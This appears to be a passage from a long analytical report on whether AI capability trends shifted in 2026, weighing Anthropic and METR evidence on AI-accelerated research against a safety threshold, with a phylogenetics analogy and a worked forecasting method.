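The formula is approximate because it assumes that the earlier models lie exactly on the line. If Opus 4.6 had scored 1.6 points below the line, for example, the first ratio would be 4.3. If the later line has to start from the old one at Opus 4.5, the second ratio falls to about 1.9. A pure level shift can therefore account for most of the range that Anthropic reported.

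J/b is the time the jump saves, here 5.1 months, so the ratio exceeds 1 by the time saved divided by the time since the breakpoint. The ratio is therefore above 2 whenever the breakpoint is less than 5.1 months old, even if the slope never changes. Both breakpoints in the table were more recent than that.

The two readings can be distinguished using later models if the breakpoint stays at Opus 4.6. If the slope had really doubled there, the ratio calculated from only the first and last models would stay at 2. If every new model is also 5.8 points above the old line, the ratio falls as follows:

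| Date of the latest model | Ratio from a pure level shift |
|---|---|
| April 7, 2026 | 3.6 |
| June 9, 2026 | 2.3 |
| September 1, 2026 | 1.7 |
| November 9, 2026 | 1.6 |

Other measures were of little help in April. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours two months earlier, and a doubling time of four months would have raised that to 17. The estimate therefore fits the old trend, but the interval is wide enough to allow a large jump.

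### The models that followed

Anthropic's next two releases, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, stayed on the old line, with Opus 4.7 about one point above it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June, was above the old line by about as much as Mythos Preview. The company reasoned that a compounding acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further above the line, and concluded that the jump had only moved the line up.

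This is the right comparison, but it was too early for a clear answer. In the 63 days between the two models, a doubled slope would have added only 2.3 points to the gap, while the 95% interval for Mythos 5's score was eight points wide.

In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic didn't interpret this as a further change of slope, but acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the picture was "not conclusive". By September it was more confident, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the Mythos Preview jump as probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The table gives the published scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

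| Model | Release in 2026 | Score in the June or July fit | Score in the September fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | – |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | – | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5 after 84 days, which is 11 points a year, slightly below the old slope of 13.6. Both scores have to come from the same fit, because Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between the June and September fits. Subtracting its June score from Mythos 5.1's September score would give only three points a year.

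The intervals are too wide to show whether the slope doubled. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the slope between them would have a standard error of about 16 points a year. A doubling would mean a slope of 27, which is only one standard error above the measured 11. Errors shared by both models would partly cancel, but the correlation between the two scores' errors would have to be about 0.75 to put a doubling two standard errors away.

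A longer period gives Anthropic's verdict more support. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, the gains within each fit add up to 4.9 points in 147 days, or 12 points a year. A doubled slope would have produced about 11 points in those 147 days. The six-point shortfall is nearly two standard errors if the errors are independent.

But the published intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two selections share most of their benchmarks, so the refits resemble each other more than indexes built from new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, if each refit uses no benchmark twice, the spread across refits is half the full sampling error. If the same holds for the AECI, the six-point shortfall is less than one standard error.

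The starting point also tends to make the next models' gains look smaller, and so the slope shallower. The score of 158.9 is the highest Anthropic measured for any version of Mythos Preview, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Anthropic also singled the model out because it was so far above the line, which makes its score more likely to be an overestimate.

The data available in September therefore somewhat favoured a level shift followed by the old slope. They provided little evidence against a slope 50% steeper and did not firmly rule out a doubling of the slope.

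### Mythos as a separate class

Mythos is a class of larger models than Opus, previously Anthropic's top class. A frontier line that runs through Opus models and then Mythos models therefore joins two classes, and some of the jump in capability may come from the switch between them.

The spring releases support this view. If the advance behind Mythos Preview had raised the company's whole trend in April, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 should also have been above the old line, but they stayed on it. Two parallel lines, one for each model class, would fit the releases up to June.

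Opus 5 doesn't fit that pattern, because it was about five points above the old line, close to the Mythos models. In the 99 days between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, the Opus class gained four points relative to the old trend, which gives a slope ratio of 2.1 by the formula above. This could be a second level shift with the same cause, if the methods behind Mythos Preview took a few months to reach the smaller class. Or Opus models may have begun to improve faster, but one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

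Anthropic also applied its record rule inconsistently. In July, Opus 5 had the highest score to date, but the company left it out of the slope-ratio calculation because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the error. Yet in September the company called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". Including Opus 5 hardly changes the slope between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but a rule for a safety threshold should specify in advance how to handle such cases.

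Separating the classes measures how fast Anthropic improves a model of a given size. The threshold concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole, which includes the gains from new classes. If a jump of 5.8 points happened once a year, the long-run slope would be 19.4 points a year, 43% above the old one. If it happened every 5.1 months, the pace of progress would double, even though an analyst could describe each jump as a one-time event. The baseline for the threshold therefore has to stay fixed instead of moving up after each jump.

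### What METR found in the autumn

METR's own tests of the models were less reassuring in September than in June. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier Claude models at Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR judged this consistent with an above-trend increase in specific skills useful for AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

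The system card for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, also includes an evaluation by METR (2026), which considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic published the card, and METR refers readers to its later assessment, which used much more internal information. In a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the card's treatment of automated research.

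METR published that later assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is one of the main reasons for METR's overall estimate that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast.

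That ratio doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic's September verdict. METR's breakpoint is about six months before Mythos Preview, so the jump falls near the middle of the later period. If models are evenly spaced, a jump of J points halfway through a period of w years adds about 1.5·J/w to the slope of a line fitted to that period. With J = 5.8 and w = 1, the jump adds 8.7 points a year, which gives a ratio of 1.6 without any lasting change in the rate of progress. METR's interval includes 1.6. On these figures, the jump plus a later slope about a quarter steeper than the old one would give a ratio of 1.9.

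dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways to test this, including versions with only Opus models, only public models, or the largest class available at each date. In dprkay's view METR's data contradict the idea that there was only a jump, so the estimate of 1.63 times the old slope allows for both a jump and a steeper line after it. That estimate depends on leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, but fitting a jump and a new slope together is a better test than a slope ratio, which credits the whole jump to the slope.

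METR also had newer data than Anthropic used in September. Its graph includes unreleased models, including Model 4, which scored very well and which dprkay thinks is a Mythos model. If the models after September are further above the old line, Anthropic's conclusion was a fair reading of its data, but later results have weakened it. The graph of only public models helps check whether the unreleased ones cause the steeper slope.

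The ratio depends on the choice of analysis more than the published interval suggests. Across METR's alternative analyses, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, it falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide.

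### Whether AI caused the change

The shape of the trend can't establish the cause, because AI-assisted research could produce a jump in level, and more staff or better ideas could produce a steeper slope. In April Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct argument was that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. It interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. If they are right, human research caused this particular jump. But the company withheld the details to protect its research, so outsiders have to rely on its account and on the external reviewers who saw more.

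Anthropic also argued that the measurement is backward-looking, because scores up to Mythos Preview reflect whatever help earlier models gave in building it, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview can contribute to its successors. This is a sound point, but it also weakens the company's reasoning in June. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, only three and a half months before it released Mythos 5, so any help from Mythos Preview might not have shown up in scores by then. In September Anthropic acknowledged that its other indicators of acceleration also lag.

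Anthropic also argued from its technical staff's estimate that, on average, Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. It calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Doubling progress would take a productivity effect roughly ten times as large.

The strength of this argument depends on how much progress rises with productivity. Suppose progress grows as productivity raised to a power ε. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a real fourfold gain would speed it up by about 75%. In that case ε is about 0.40, and a 5.6-fold gain would double progress. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their productivity, which would weaken the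 case for a large effect at either value of ε.

Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims by employees that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it mainly checked positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

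METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject. Its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, found the staff survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

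By August the estimates were close to the threshold. The company's public risk report that month described a large speed-up of research from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The errors in these estimates are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have described the evidence better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

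In November METR estimated that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This makes it harder to attribute the whole speed-up to the larger Mythos class. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of the April jump, because people could have produced that jump and AI could have driven later progress.

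Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if METR's central estimates are right, whether Anthropic has reached its threshold depends on how the company applies it. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, just short of the "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" that Anthropic looked for in April. On Cotra's reading of the policy, total progress has to double and automation only has to be a plausible cause, so the same estimates would put the company at the threshold.

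## Explaining a change and forecasting from it

Knowing that a break is real isn't enough to identify its cause, because several things usually change at about the same time. Forecasters need other evidence to choose between explanations, and often have to make predictions before that evidence exists.

### One event and many candidate causes

Suppose the ancestor of one group of primates began to eat fruit, evolved colour vision and formed larger social groups, all on the branch where its brain grew. Its living descendants have all three traits and other primates have none. In a regression, each trait is a column with a one for every descendant and a zero for every other species. The three columns are identical, so the traits fit the brain data equally well. Measuring more species from either group doesn't help to separate their effects.

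Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, argue that this problem affects most methods for comparing species. They show why with a common test for whether two traits evolve together. Suppose each trait arose only once on a tree with total branch length T, and both arose on the same branch of length t. If the traits are unrelated, two separate events had to happen on that branch, which has probability (t/T)². If one trait always brings the other, only one event had to happen there, which has probability t/T. The data therefore favour a link by a factor of T/t.

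If the whole tree is 100 times as long as the branch, the test favours a link by 100 to 1, whatever the traits are. For example, milk and middle ear bones both arose on the branch leading to mammals, so the test would strongly favour a link between them. Adding enough species to double the tree's length would raise the ratio to 200 to 1 without adding a new origin of either trait.

Uyeda and colleagues don't think this result is completely unreasonable, since two rare events on one branch are a real coincidence. But researchers rarely pick traits at random. They look for features that define a group such as mammals, so they will naturally find pairs that arose on the same branch.

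Correcting for shared ancestry doesn't solve the problem either. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits that both jumped on a single branch. Regressions on independent contrasts often showed a significant relationship between the traits, and did so more often when the jump was larger, because one extreme contrast dominated the regression.

Independent recurrences can help distinguish between possible causes. If a distant lineage also began to eat fruit and its brain grew, but it never evolved colour vision, fruit would become a better explanation for brain growth than colour vision. Knowledge of mechanisms can also rule out a candidate without a second event. For example, we can tell that milk glands play no part in the growth of ear bones without observing another origin of mammals.

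Even one partial recurrence can be informative. An earlier study of 22 lizard species found that how a lizard escapes predators explained its share of fast muscle fibres far better than how it hunts. But much of the evidence came from horned lizards, which are unusual in many other ways. Uyeda and colleagues tested the escape explanation against shifts placed anywhere on the evolutionary tree, and it kept only part of its support. They could separate the two explanations largely because one other lizard hides from predators as horned lizards do but lacks their extreme muscles.

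### The three changes of 2024

Within a few months in 2024, AI models began to write out long reasoning before answering, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computation for each answer. Epoch AI notes that these changes were correlated but not identical, so "reasoning model" is only a rough label for all of them. A column for any one of the three would be almost the same as Epoch AI's column for reasoning models.

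Companies adopted the package at different times, so each adoption is something like an independent recurrence. If the package raised capability, each company's scores should have jumped when that company adopted it. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. It shows each company's pace before adoption, measured from its first leading model released between February and May 2024, and its pace afterwards, measured up to its highest-scoring model.

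| Company | First reasoning model on the index | Gain over its best earlier model | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 7.6 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | 6.6 | 13 | 10 |
| Google | January 2025 | 1.0 | 14 | 13 |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | 7.5 | 12 | 16 |

Three of the four companies made a large gain when they adopted the package, although Anthropic's earlier pace would have produced about four of its 7.5 points. Google's large gain came two months after its first reasoning model, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.4 points higher. Gains at several dates are better evidence that the package raised the level than a single break in the industry trend would be.

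The evidence for a lasting change of slope is weaker. Only OpenAI's pace rose sharply, and DeepSeek's fell. Each pace is calculated from only two models. The other companies were also catching up with OpenAI in 2024, so their earlier paces may have been unusually fast. The four cases aren't fully independent, because companies copied one another's methods.

AI help with research is an unlikely cause of the 2024 acceleration, because the models of early 2024 could do little of that work. Better training data remains a possible cause.

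### Separating the ingredients

The companies' histories can't show which part of the package mattered most. Researchers need models with some of the parts but not others to find that out.

In March 2025 DeepSeek released a new version of V3, the non-reasoning model that shares its base with R1. The company said it had kept the base model and used reinforcement learning techniques from R1, but the new version had no separate reasoning stage. It scored 137.1, a gain of 4.0 points, or 60% of R1's gain.

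This suggests that better post-training produced much of the improvement, even without long reasoning. However, each score has an interval several points wide, and the new V3 may also have written longer answers than the old one. Epoch AI's date rule would classify the new V3 as a reasoning model, so a forecaster who relied on the label would miss this comparison.

Greater spending on pre-training might also explain the change. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it called the model its largest, but without long reasoning GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, less than R1. A larger base model alone therefore didn't match the package.

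Controlled training experiments are more reliable than comparisons between commercial releases. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model on only 1,000 worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its score on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 8 to 15. When they forced it to reason for longer, it solved 17. Long reasoning can therefore produce large gains without reinforcement learning in the final model. But a Google reasoning model had written the solutions, so reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly.

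In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given a large number of attempts. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach occasionally. Longer or more varied training could have a different effect.

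A fuller experiment would start from one base model and vary reinforcement learning, reasoning length and computation separately. To add computation without long reasoning, researchers could have the model write many short answers and take the most common one. They could also vary the amount of reinforcement learning while capping every model's answers at the same length.

However, holding one ingredient constant isn't always right. Uyeda and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on birds. Larger birds might be more likely to migrate, or migration might lead to larger bodies, and both accounts can produce identical data. A biologist estimating the full effect of body size on abundance should control for migration if it affects body size, but not if body size affects migration. Similarly, if reinforcement learning teaches a model to use more computation well, comparing models at equal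 computation leaves out part of the effect of reinforcement learning.

Tasks without automatic checking could also help show what caused the acceleration, since Epoch AI's evidence for it comes mostly from mathematics and programming. If reinforcement learning in those subjects was the cause, legal argument or research judgement should have improved less, unless the skills transfer. If longer reasoning was the cause, progress should have sped up wherever extra thought helps. Hong's tests on real office tasks are the right kind of evidence, but they cover only one period, so they can't show whether progress sped up in 2024.

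### Whether gains from reinforcement learning will slow

The cause of a faster trend matters to a forecaster because it affects how long the trend can last. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2025) argued that developers could increase the computation for reasoning training very quickly at first because they were starting from a low level. OpenAI had increased it about tenfold between o1 and o3. Once reasoning training used a large share of all training computation, it could grow only as fast as the total, which was about fourfold a year.

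The effect could be large. Suppose reinforcement learning supplied eight of the 14 points a year while its computation grew tenfold every four months, and each tenfold increase added the same number of points. If that growth slowed to fourfold a year, reinforcement learning would supply only 1.6 points a year, and the total pace would fall to 7.6 points a year, close to the slope for non-reasoning models.

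Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied the question experimentally in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Success rates followed S-shaped curves as training continued. Some training methods reached higher ceilings than others, while many smaller choices affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. The researchers could predict the rest of a run from its early part, and did so for one run of 100,000 processor hours.

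These results show diminishing returns from a given method on a given set of problems. They don't show that general capability will level off, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and developers can move on to harder problems or better methods.

The index showed no slowdown up to mid-2026. On Epoch AI's reasoning line, scores rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. In October, Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that pre-training, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and software for AI agents were all still producing gains. Either reinforcement learning hasn't reached the limit that You described, or other improvements have made up for it.

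Todd considered four explanations for why Anthropic's Mythos Preview was above the trend in spring 2026. The first was a fluke, which wouldn't last. The second was an unusually large training run, which would bring future gains forward without a lasting change in pace. The third was general skill at long tasks, which could keep progress on those tasks fast, and the fourth was AI-assisted research, which could make it faster still. He found the first two most plausible and suggested checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above the trend.

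### Weighting the three projections

A forecaster who isn't sure whether a trend has changed can give each possibility a weight and combine the resulting predictions. For example, they could use this method to forecast whether a leading model released at the end of 2027 will score at least 190 on the ECI.

The starting weights should come from how often trends have changed in the past. Epoch AI's overall records from March 2023 to June 2026 contain one well-supported break, or two if the more recent acceleration at Anthropic counts. That is one break every 1.6 to 3.2 years. At that rate, the chance of a new break in the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 would be roughly 13% to 26%. The example uses 20%, split equally between a level shift and a slope change.

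The forecaster also has to say how large each change might be. Earlier jumps were about five or six points, so the example uses a level shift of five. For the slope change, it assumes the pace doubled to 28 points a year in late August, which would put the trend three points above the old line by November 9. These are rough choices, and the forecaster should make them before seeing the new score.

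After each release, the forecaster multiplies each weight by

exp(−d²/(2s²))

and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Here d is the distance between the actual and predicted scores, and s is the typical prediction error. The example sets s to three points, which is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's prediction interval. Fable 5.2 scored 174.

| Projection | Weight before | Predicted score | Weight after | Line reaches 190 | Chance of 190 at end of 2027 |
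|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 168 | 41% | June 2028 | 2% |
| Level shift | 10% | 173 | 36% | January 2028 | 37% |
| Slope change | 10% | 171 | 23% | July 2027 | Nearly 100% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 37%, up from 15% before the release. This probability is more informative than the weighted average of the three dates, which is in early February 2028, because the projections range from July 2027 to June 2028.

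The next table shows how the weights would change after two more major releases, 53 and 106 days later. Each row uses scores close to one of the three lines, and the releases in the first row don't set a record.

| Next two scores | No change | Level shift | Slope change | Chance of 190 at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 and 172 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 175 and 177 | 5% | 64% | 32% | 55% |
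| 175 and 179 | 1% | 55% | 44% | 64% |

In this example, two releases would be enough to tell a lasting change from a fluke, but not to tell a level shift from a slope change. Even in the last row, where both scores fall on the steeper line, the level shift remains slightly more likely. If the forecaster had started with 20% on a slope change and 10% on a level shift, the slope change would end up with 61%. Because the starting weights have a large effect, the forecaster should publish results for more than one set of weights.

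The calculation also treats the errors in the scores as independent. If the three models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, "no change" would have a weight of 22% in the last row instead of 1%. For the same reason, the example doesn't count GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score in November as a separate release.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have recently erred more by doubting a real acceleration than by believing in a false one. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

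| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

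In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster trend after 2024 would continue or fall back to the slower one. He often forecast halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. With Epoch AI's earlier estimates of 8.3 points a year for the slower trend and 15.5 for the faster one, a halfway forecast would have been 5.4 points too low after 18 months, or about four months of progress at the faster pace. Ignoring the break completely would have doubled the error to 10.8 points. Accepting it completely would have produced an error of the same size if the trend had fallen back.

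A halfway forecast was therefore reasonable if the two outcomes seemed equally likely. Todd's error also came partly from not fully appreciating that benchmark scores can rise by similar ratios instead of equal numbers of percentage points.

Forecasts of rapid progress have also been wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI development that they had helped write. By February 2026, measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. The scenario was still more accurate than many slower forecasts.

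A single forecaster can make both mistakes within weeks. In January 2026 a METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, the researcher raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. METR measured about 40 hours in November, which is at the top of the original range but less than half the revised estimate, although differences between the task sets make the comparison rough.

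Todd's comparison is good evidence against assuming that a well-supported acceleration will soon disappear, but weaker evidence for expecting another acceleration after every high score. Most of the forecasts cover the same 18 months and missed the same fast trend, so they aren't independent failures and may reflect a single surprise, just as many species can inherit one change from a shared ancestor.

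The cost of a mistake should affect what people do, not the probability they report. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a real acceleration. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p of a real acceleration satisfies

p > F/(F + M)

If missing an acceleration would be four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 20%, and the 23% weight on a slope change after Fable 5.2 would justify action. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and that weight would be too low.

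### A reporting template

A short report can record the evidence, the forecast and the plan for revising it. The entries below use the Fable 5.2 example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a leading model released at the end of 2027 score at least 190 on the public ECI? |
| Measure and version | The score of 174 comes from November 2026 and the trend line from September. Epoch AI changed its method between them. |
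| Reference class | The 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Result | 174, against a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 |
| Other results checked | List every model and index examined since the last report, including those on trend. |
| Level and slope | About six points above the old line. There are too few later models to estimate a new slope. |
| Possible faults | Luck, a stretched scale, or a different choice of models |
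| Possible causes | List the candidates and any comparison that separates them. None does so yet. |
| Weights for no change, level shift and slope change | 80%, 10% and 10% before the release; 41%, 36% and 23% after it |
| Forecast | 37%, with results for other starting weights |
| Next review | After two more major releases, and again after four, with all models rescored together |
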